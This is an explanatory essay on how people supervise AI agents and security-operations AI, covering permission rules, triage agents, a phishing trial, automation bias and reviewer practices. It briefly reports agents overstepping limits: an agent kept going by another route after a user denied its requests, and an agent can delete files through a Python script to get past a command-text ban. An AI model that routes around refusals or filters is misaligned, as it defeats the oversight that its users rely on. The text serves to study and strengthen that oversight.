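Writing rules before the agent starts should avoid both fatigue and wrong guesses, because people can decide calmly what they want. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

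One group of participants approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set four rules before starting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
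|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

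Most of the rules postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much more than people who saw the same descriptions without having written rules. Writing the rules may have made its members feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned people at random at first but later put all new recruits in the rules group. Engineers might write firmer rules than people who have never supervised an agent.

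The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, though in a simulation that always recognised which rule applied. Real harnesses often check the text of a command, so an agent can get around a ban on the deletion command `rm` by deleting the file from a Python script. Zhong and colleagues found such filters failing in 52 of their reports. A written instruction to the agent is weaker still, since the agent may ignore it or lose it when a long session is shortened to fit the model's memory. It is safer to enforce the rule where the effect occurs, for example by giving the agent an account without permission to delete the live database.

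A refusal at a prompt can be just as easy to get around. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the earlier refusals. Someone who denies a command may object only to that command, or to the result it would produce. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people say which they mean. An engineer who refuses to let the agent delete the shop's customer records should not have to refuse again when the agent proposes to empty the table that holds them.

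## Reviewing AI security verdicts and responses

Engineers who approve a coding agent's actions are mostly supervising work on their own task. In a security operations center (SOC), an analyst who approves an AI system's proposal can take a colleague's laptop offline or close the only investigation there will be into an attack. The harm from a mistake and the best way to check for one depend on what the AI system has proposed.

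### Verdicts, containment, rules and fixes

An analyst may have to approve four main kinds of AI output. A verdict classifies an alert as harmless or as part of an attack. A *containment action* limits an attack's spread, for example by isolating a machine or blocking an account. A *detection rule* tells monitoring software which activity should raise an alert. A software fix closes a security hole.

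| AI output | Cost of a wrong yes | Cost of a wrong no | Cost of delay | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of "harmless" | An attack continues, perhaps unseen | Time spent on a harmless event | Small if the verdict is right | Find evidence of a harmless cause |
| Verdict of "attack" | Wasted time or needless containment | An attack continues | The attacker gains time | Open the log entries behind the main claim |
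| Containment action | Someone can't work, or a service stops | The attack spreads | Often high, sometimes within minutes | Confirm the target, what depends on it and how to undo the action |
| Detection rule | Floods of false alarms, or attacks that slip past | A known kind of attack stays invisible | Small, unless the attack is already spreading | Run it on old logs and on a recorded attack |
| Software fix | A broken feature, or a hole that only looks closed | The hole stays open | Grows once attackers know of the hole | Repeat the attack on the fixed version, then review the code |

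A verdict of "harmless" needs an especially close check. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common AI agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack. The attack had caused 225 of these alerts. Each agent searched the logs, then either closed the alert or passed it to a person. Every design wrongly closed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts.

The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30.3 percent when at least one search returned a record. Asking an agent to review its own reasoning didn't help. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong.

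A search that finds nothing may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong hour or the wrong machine. "No other suspicious activity" would therefore not be enough to close the alert on the accountant's laptop. An entry in the IT department's schedule for the same script at the same time would be much better evidence that the script was legitimate.

Tsegai and colleagues built a similar requirement into a new design. An investigator agent proposes a verdict, and a challenger that cannot see the investigator's private reasoning tries to refute it. A judge agent may close the alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough. The design missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to people.

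The improvement is large, but Tsegai and colleagues tested the design on the same alerts whose failures had inspired it. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Attacks also make up a far smaller share of alerts in working SOCs. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement from one SOC, where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The new design's scores imply that it sent the analyst about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At those rates, a queue of 10,000 alerts would contain one real attack and give the analyst nearly 120 false alarms to read.

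When reviewing a containment action, the analyst should consider the target as carefully as the verdict. The same evidence might justify isolating an accountant's laptop but not the server that runs payroll. The analyst should also ask whether the action is enough, since isolating one machine achieves little if the attacker still has a stolen password.

A detection rule affects every future alert of its kind, so one mistake can cause harm repeatedly. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC workers, and many of the engineers stressed that rules need careful tuning. One had tried writing rules with an AI model, but it lacked knowledge of the products involved and mixed things up.

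A team can run a proposed rule on last month's logs to count the alerts it would have raised, and on a recorded attack to check that it raises an alert. Proposals to silence a noisy rule need the same tests, because silencing a rule is like closing all its future alerts unread.

A software fix can go through ordinary pull request review with one extra test. The reviewer repeats the attack on the old version to confirm that it works, then on the fixed version to confirm that it fails. Delay matters more than it would for a new feature, but containing the problem can allow time for review. If the shop discovers that its old reset links still work, it can switch off password resets by email for an afternoon while an engineer reviews the fix, then release it in stages.

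### Acting before review

Suppose the alert about the accountant's laptop arrives when the only analyst on duty is busy for the next 40 minutes. The organisation has to weigh the harm malware could do in that time against the harm of isolating a healthy laptop.

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, W the extra harm that a real attack would do during the wait, and F the harm from an unnecessary isolation. Acting first is better on average when:

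p × W > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + W)

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use the same formula to decide whether to pass an alert to an analyst. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth passing on when the chance of an attack is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the decision whether to act before review, W is smaller than the full harm of an attack, because the analyst will still look at the alert 40 minutes later.

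These costs are invented and measured in hours of staff time:

| Machine | Unnecessary isolation (F) | Real attack during a 40-minute wait (W) | Act first if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant's laptop | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| Payroll server on payday | 300 | 100 | 75% |

If the harm grows steadily and an analyst answers in two minutes, W for the laptop falls to 2.4 hours and the threshold rises to about 45 percent. An organisation might therefore let its AI system isolate laptops by itself at night but have it ask for approval during the day, when analysts can answer quickly.

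Thurner and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about automatic responses. One analyst thought delay was the greater risk, because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automatic action was too dangerous. Both could be right, depending on the target, because a stopped server may be harder to restore than a locked account.

Some organisations already let automated systems act before human review. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that it had automated parts of its response, including the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that automatically contains threats to Microsoft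 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches them to each task's complexity and risk.

The formula works only if p is realistic, so the team should first check the AI system's stated confidence against past cases. An attacker could also trigger false alarms until the system had locked out half the staff. It is therefore sensible to limit how many machines or accounts the system can block in an hour, and to keep a list of those it must never block without approval.

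A named analyst should review the block soon afterwards and decide whether to keep or lift it. If nobody has looked within, say, 30 minutes, the system should call someone else. Letting the block expire unreviewed would be risky, because an attacker could wait for it to end.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Much of an analyst's work involves verdicts that leave time for review, such as whether an email that an employee reported as suspicious is *phishing*. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, or into running malware. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's own agent for this job in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

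The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email. Those the agent had called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or any mention of AI.

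The emails came from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch by reversing some of the agent's verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. Every analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a planted "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a planted "malicious" verdict, but only the aware group saw the verdicts.

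| Type of email | Result | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly cleared by the agent | Analyst missed it | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Analyst agreed | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Analyst made the same error | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, correctly identified | Analyst agreed | 82% | 88% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts (the aware group) were much more likely than the control group to miss a malicious email that the agent had cleared, and they raised fewer false alarms about harmless emails it had cleared. Applying the signal detection formulas to the cleared emails gives a d′ of 1.34 for the control group and 1.18 for the aware group, so the two groups were similarly able to tell malicious emails from harmless ones. The criterion c was −0.28 for the control group and 0.49 for the aware group, so the aware group needed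 much more evidence to call a cleared email malicious.

Some of that change was reasonable, because Bono had told the aware group that about 95 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. The order of the emails may also have contributed. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email after the first five, when they may have been tired or expecting harmless emails, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group's miss rate would help separate these explanations, but the paper gives miss rates only for the other two groups.

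Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53 percent longer on malicious emails than the control group, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but its totals make sense only in minutes.) The six-point difference on harmless emails wrongly called malicious could easily be chance. But each analyst saw only one such email, so a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 13 points lower to 25 points higher. The trial found no measurable deference to these verdicts, but it did not rule deference out.

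Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, although they did not judge each email six times as fast. The figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts read only the emails it flags as malicious. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, it falls to 3.1. In both cases, Bono attributes 83 percent of the gain to leaving the cleared emails unread and 17 percent to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Only about 12 percent of the emails were malicious, so removing the harmless ones makes each remaining email about eight times as likely to be malicious.

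### Closing cleared emails unread

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts never see them. Bono recommends this, arguing that analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict mostly agree with it anyway. Whether it is a good idea depends on how many malicious emails analysts would still catch if they reviewed the closed ones, and how much effort that would take.

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious. The agent's recall, or detection rate, is 80 percent, so it catches 96 of the malicious emails. Its precision is also 80 percent, meaning that 80 percent of the emails it calls malicious really are. It therefore calls 120 emails malicious in total and clears the other 880, including 24 that are malicious.

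If analysts read the cleared emails and perform like the aware group, they catch 54 percent of the 24, or about 13. They also raise false alarms about 14 percent of the 856 harmless ones, or about 120. The trial's reading times and error rates give these totals:

| Arrangement | Hours of reading | Malicious emails caught, of 120 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 39 | 99 | 311 |
| Agent's verdict shown, analysts read everything | 32 | 97 | 133 |
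| Agent's verdict shown, cleared emails closed unread | 5 | 84 | 13 |

Closing the cleared emails unread saves about 27 hours of reading and avoids 120 false alarms, but lets 13 more malicious emails through. Bono reports no statistically significant loss of detection with an agent of this accuracy, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss as large as the one in the table.

If each false alarm takes another ten minutes to resolve, reading the cleared emails takes about 47 hours in total, or 3.6 hours for each malicious email caught. The reading is worthwhile when a missed email causes more than 3.6 hours of harm on average. If one missed email in 100 leads to a break-in that takes 500 hours to clean up, the average harm is five hours and the reading is worthwhile. If only one in 1,000 does, the average harm is half an hour and the reading isn't worthwhile.

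Having analysts read the emails is harder to justify when fewer are malicious. If only 10 of the 1,000 emails are malicious and the agent is equally accurate, it wrongly clears two. Analysts would spend roughly 50 hours to catch about one of them. The estimate of 13 in the main example is probably optimistic, because Bono planted the errors in emails that the agent had judged correctly, and emails the agent really misjudges may be harder for people too.

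A sensible compromise is for analysts to read the cleared emails sent to people whose accounts could be used to do the most damage, such as finance staff and system administrators, and a random sample of the rest. Hiding the agent's verdict from the analysts should help. At the control group's rates, they would catch 20 of the 24 wrongly cleared emails but also raise about 300 false alarms, so this kind of review is practical only for a small part of the queue.

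### What SOC staff worry about

The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worry about the kind of error that the phishing trial exposed. They came from 17 organisations and were seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers, and three people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models before the interviews, which took place between January 2025 and April 2026.

False alarms have long been a major complaint in SOCs. As the interviewees handed more work to AI, they began to worry instead about attacks that the AI misses and nobody else checks for. The security chief of the large company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five AI risks they discussed, and a few admitted they didn't always check the AI's output. One SOC manager feared that complacency would let the AI make more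 and more decisions without anyone noticing.

Most interviewees rejected AI for core security decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, but valued it for writing reports and summarising news about threats. Many thought that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisations. In one SOC, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night and the model had no data showing they were routine. About half the interviewees blamed unreliable output partly on the poor information that SOCs gave the models.

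A majority wanted AI to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, but only if the analysts have time to examine the extra alerts. Hundreds of extra alerts a day could bring back the overload the AI was meant to relieve.

These are the interviewees' opinions, and some concern models that are now nearly two years old. The researchers also chose the five risks and explained them to the interviewees, which may have made over-reliance seem more prominent. Still, the phishing trial gives them good reason to worry about over-reliance.

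### Evidence from deployed agents

Most research on AI in SOCs is still not done in working SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or field use. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using a Dropzone AI product completed investigations 45 to 61 percent faster and with 22 to 29 percent higher accuracy, but the investigations were simulated.

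The most detailed account of a deployed agent is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and built an AI assistant for their colleagues. The assistant searched the logs and drafted a report on each alert, but it could not change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026.

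The analysts reused at least part of the draft in 91 percent of their final reports, but kept the assistant's verdict in only 67 percent of cases and its recommended action in 69 percent. They removed the recommended action in the other 34 cases, a few times because someone had already taken it.

Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Of the 40 alerts the assistant was uncertain about, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these involved a tunnelling service that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. This fits the interviewees' complaint that AI models lack context.

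In all seven outright disagreements, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. Banstola and colleagues considered only one of the seven a clear error by the assistant and the rest matters of judgement. No analyst changed any of the assistant's 38 "harmless" verdicts to an attack. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody checked them independently, and the phishing trial suggests that analysts who see such a verdict miss more of its errors.

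The analysts examined at least some of the evidence. In one draft, the assistant invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and an analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in its first four weeks, but they used it more after it began attaching screenshots from the threat databases and other tools it had searched. A language model can invent search results, but separate software took the screenshots, so analysts could check a claim without repeating the search.

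Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three most frequent users 30 to 50 percent of their time. The estimate relies on the analysts' own guesses of how long the work took without the assistant, and the analysts chose which alerts to give it. The assistant mostly ran on a fairly small model inside the university, so a stronger model might reach better verdicts.

Elastic, which sells security software, reports a larger improvement in its own SOC. At first, its AI verdicts matched the analysts' decisions about 60 percent of the time, and analysts stopped reading the AI's summaries because they couldn't trust them. Elastic then gave its agents the instructions attached to each detection rule, details of the employee involved, and the outcomes of similar cases from the past 30 days. The match rate rose to 92 percent with the same model.

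The figure Elastic calls accuracy measures how often analysts agree with the AI. Analysts can see the AI's verdict before they decide, and a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to them, fills in the notes and closes it. Disagreeing takes more work. If analysts clicked the button every time, the figure would rise to 100 percent, whether or not the AI was right. The better context probably improved the verdicts, as the backup example suggests it should, but the figure can't show by how much.

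Elastic also tells its agents to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth. This lets the agents learn from corrections, but if an analyst wrongly agrees that an attack is harmless, the closed case becomes evidence that the next similar attack is harmless too. Agreement between the agents and analysts could then rise because both are making the same mistake. To check for this, Elastic could have analysts judge a random sample of alerts before they see the AI's verdict or the outcomes of similar cases.

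## Keeping reviewers sceptical

A team can check whether reviewers are sceptical only if their scepticism involves steps that leave a record. A team that only tells the analyst who clicks "Close Case: AI Correct" to think more critically can't see whether they do. In most reviews, it is enough for the reviewer to state what would show that the output is wrong, look for that evidence, and write down why they accepted the output.

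For the shop's reset-link change, the record might read, "This change is wrong if an old link still resets a password. I tried one from last March on the test system and the page rejected it, so I accepted the change." An analyst could likewise check the IT department's schedule, and record the result, before accepting that the accountant's laptop is infected.

A reviewer can obey an instruction to be careful without doing any of these acts, just by reading the same lines more slowly, and nobody can tell afterwards whether they complied. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites similar evidence from medicine, where checklists and pauses at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias.

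The written reason can become a formality too, especially if the reviewer lets an AI model write it. Someone should therefore pick a few records each month and try to repeat the checks.

### Confidence in AI and reported critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of tasks. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Those who skipped critical thinking cited time pressure, the limits of their job, and not knowing a subject well enough to improve the AI's answer.

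The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people miss errors, because nobody checked whether the AI's answers were right or whether the workers caught the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to observe their own thinking, so they asked workers about acts that signal it, such as checking an answer against another source. Workers who are sure of their own skills may simply describe their habits more favourably.

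The direction of the link is also uncertain. Confidence may lead people to check less, but people who check less find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose confidence. And someone who rarely checks an AI that is good at a task may be making a sensible choice. Experiments give better evidence, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and decide who works under which conditions.

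### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people stop and think before they can continue. Human-first review is an example.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions of the idea with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons, but it was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed workers the suggestion at once. In the three forcing designs, workers either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

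| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, the share of right answers when the AI was wrong more than tripled, but workers with no AI still did nearly twice as well on those meals. The benefit was smaller for the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. Agreement with wrong suggestions there fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than just waiting.

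The forcing designs improved results, but users rated them as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. On average, users liked and trusted them only slightly less, but those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A team that picks the review tool its engineers like most could therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

Later experiments don't settle whether forcing helps people catch errors. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Average scores were 33 percent for people without AI, 49 percent for people who could consult ChatGPT from the start, and 67 percent for people who could first answer alone and then consult ChatGPT. The last group also used about twice as many of the prompts on offer. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment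 shows that an earlier attempt can make people more willing to use good advice. The same willingness might have lowered their scores if the advice had been bad.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review five AI-written plans for writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans, but it differed reliably only from the "what if" group, not from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

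Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question works best, but their adjusted statistical model gives the group asked that question the lowest accuracy. The model exactly reverses the raw ranking of the four groups. It also estimates higher accuracy on faulty plans, although raw accuracy was lower on those. Someone may have coded right answers as wrong, in which case the model would support the conclusion. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

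People who make their own judgement first can also still be swayed by advice, as the pathologists' experiment showed. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate had more influence under time pressure, so requiring a first answer may do little for a reviewer with five minutes per change. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

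It still seems reasonable to have a person review high-risk changes before seeing the AI's comments, because this keeps some of the reviewer's findings independent of the AI's. But the reviewer has to write something specific. A reviewer can meet a tool's requirement for a first opinion by writing "Looks fine so far", but that makes no claim that the AI's comments could contradict.

### Explanations that make checking easier

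Explaining an AI's answer to reviewers doesn't ensure that they will spot bad reasoning. In the meal experiment, every AI suggestion came with an explanation, yet people who saw both at once were right only 8 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. Their experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

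An explanation is more useful when it makes checking easier, as the screenshots did for the university analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study. For example, a link to the log entry lets an analyst see what a laptop did, whereas a paragraph explaining that its behaviour "matches known malware" gives them more to read but no evidence to check.

Reviewers can miss mistakes even when checking is easy. The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and its mistakes came from overlooking the one with the most carbohydrate. Workers could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but most didn't. Missing items are hard to notice in a list, as missing code is in a pull request. Asking reviewers to make the comparison would probably help. For example, a reviewer could list the kinds of reset link that exist before reading which ones the agent tested.

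### Seeded errors as practice

A *seeded error* is a known error that a team places in the review queue. Seeded errors let teams measure reviewers' performance, and may also improve it by making faults less rare.

Airports already do something similar with software that projects a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener who spots it that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the practice.

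The same paper reports four experiments in which students searched for letters. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 25 contained a T. They also did a round with 50 extra displays. For about half the students, all the extra displays contained a T and appeared at random among the others. The rest saw the extra displays in one block, half of which contained a T. After each extra display, the program showed the right answer. Both arrangements helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent.

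The improvement did not spread to other targets. In the second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When every extra display contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often, but they didn't inspect more shapes in total. A software team that seeds only missing permission checks may therefore make reviewers better at finding those but no better at finding other flaws.

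The fourth experiment gave some students no feedback. The extra displays still helped, raising detection of the more frequently seeded letter from 70.5 to 78.9 percent across both groups. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a searcher who misses a seeded target won't otherwise know it was there.

These experiments added many extra targets. In the first, the random extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10 to 25 percent. If 20 of a team's 1,000 changes are faulty, reaching 25 percent would take 307 seeded faults. If each took half an hour to review, reviewers would spend more than 150 extra hours on them. Seeding is more practical in the high-risk tier. With 50 changes, one of them faulty, about 15 seeded faults would reach the same share. Nobody knows whether far fewer seeded faults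 would help.

The seeded faults should also resemble the silent defects the team fears, such as a forgotten refund or an old link. Reviewers should know that seeding takes place, and the release system must block every seeded change, even if a reviewer approves it.

### Seeding compared with a second reader

Reviewing seeded errors takes time that a team could use to have two people review each change. Chen and Howe compared the two approaches in a laboratory imitation of breast screening. In one arrangement, two students examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one student examined each image and used the time saved to look at *catch trials*, extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent, and the students knew the purpose of these extra images.

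When the target was a letter, students in the catch-trial arrangement probably found more targets, but it was unclear whether they had become better at telling targets from distractors. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Students again found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent. Their sensitivity was about the same as with double reading, and Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

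Both experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers each, but they suggest why the newer experiments with seeded letters went better. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so searchers who look harder find more Ts without mistaking other things for them. A blurred disc remains ambiguous even after a closer look, as does much faulty code. In such cases, seeding may mainly make reviewers more willing to reject.

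The evidence on double reading is also mixed. Some experiments found that it reduced misses of rare targets, but others found that when one person missed a target, the second tended to miss it too. This may depend on why the first person missed it. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, whereas people missed some faint targets consistently. A second reader could catch a comparison sign that the first misread by chance, but would need to know something the first doesn't to catch faults like the old reset links.

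### Remedies that failed

Researchers have tried many other ways to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) summarises seven early attempts by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. These included making people respond more slowly, having two people search together, and adding other, more common targets. Only one attempt raised detection, by giving searchers short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback, but it also raised false alarms.

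Showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at also failed to make them search more thoroughly. This suggests that review tools that track which files a person has opened may not make reviews more thorough either. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like a target removed the effect, but it also produced a false alarm in every display without a target. When another team added a second question asking whether the chosen item really was a target, people began missing rare targets again.

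That last result suggests that asking code reviewers to name the riskiest line may not help if they then decide by eye whether it is wrong. They also need new evidence after naming the line and before judging it, such as the result of running the code on an old link.

### Telling reviewers how they did

Feedback can make people less likely to report rare errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. On average, their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

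The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every item (95 percent interval, 0.08 to 1.86). This is probably because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. Congratulating reviewers on a dashboard each time an approved change causes no incident could have the same effect.

Summaries after a block of items showed no such effect, but all six estimates for them came from one publication. The main comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias.

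This is consistent with the advice to give feedback on seeded errors. In the random-placement version of the letter experiment, the feedback was always about a display that contained a target, so it reminded students that targets existed. A reasonable policy is to tell reviewers promptly about seeded errors and escaped defects, and to leave routine successes for a weekly or monthly summary.

Misleading feedback can make people more willing to report a target. In one experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers told searchers that they had missed a target in 20 percent of the displays they had correctly called empty. The searchers then found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Doing this to colleagues would be dishonest, and they would soon find out by looking at the code.

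### Accountability and the option of not knowing

People might check more carefully if they were held accountable for the result. The closest direct test of this used money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was usually or always wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

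Access to the AI made people far less willing to say they didn't know. In the first experiment, they said so 36 percent of the time without AI but only 6 percent with it. In the second study, average confidence scores rose from about 30 to 76. People were still less willing to say they didn't know when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many review tools.

Some participants in the second study gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with AI, the incentive raised the share of right answers from 10 to 17 percent and slightly reduced how often they asked for advice. People with the same incentive but no AI were right 33 percent of the time. The group with the incentive and AI still declined only 2 percent of the questions, although most of its answers lost money and declining cost nothing.

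Consequences therefore seem to help a little, at least when they follow each decision. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which went to top performers instead, was ineffective. Being watched may help too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

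Losing 10 cents is very different from explaining a decision to a colleague, and fear of blame could just as easily make reviewers reject everything. It is better to hold reviewers accountable by requiring a reason that someone else can check. The review form should also offer "can't tell" beside "approve" and "reject", and choosing it should take no more paperwork than approving. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that people will still use this option too rarely, so managers should treat a "can't tell" answer as useful information, not as a failure to finish the job.

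### Rotation and practice without AI

Rotating reviewers and having them work without AI are often suggested, but there is little direct evidence for either. Rotation makes sense as a response to tiredness, but reviewers who move between systems lose the local knowledge that helps them catch faults such as the old reset links. Having an engineer alternate between reviewing and writing code for the same system is safer.

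Reviewers also aren't interchangeable. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that five measures, including visual memory and sustained attention, explained more than half of the variation in how well they searched for rare target letters. Students who did well when half the displays contained a target also tended to do well when a tenth did. Finding letters may have little to do with finding faults in code, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rota of six reviewers gives the same protection every day.

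Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they don't use, which is a reason to practise without AI. The survey's link between self-confidence and critical thinking fits this argument but doesn't show that practice would increase either. An engineer could write one small change by hand each week in the code they review, and an analyst could judge a sample of alerts before seeing the AI's verdict. Short, regular practice seems better than an annual course, since Chen and Howe note that the effect of a short run of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen items.

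### Too much suspicion

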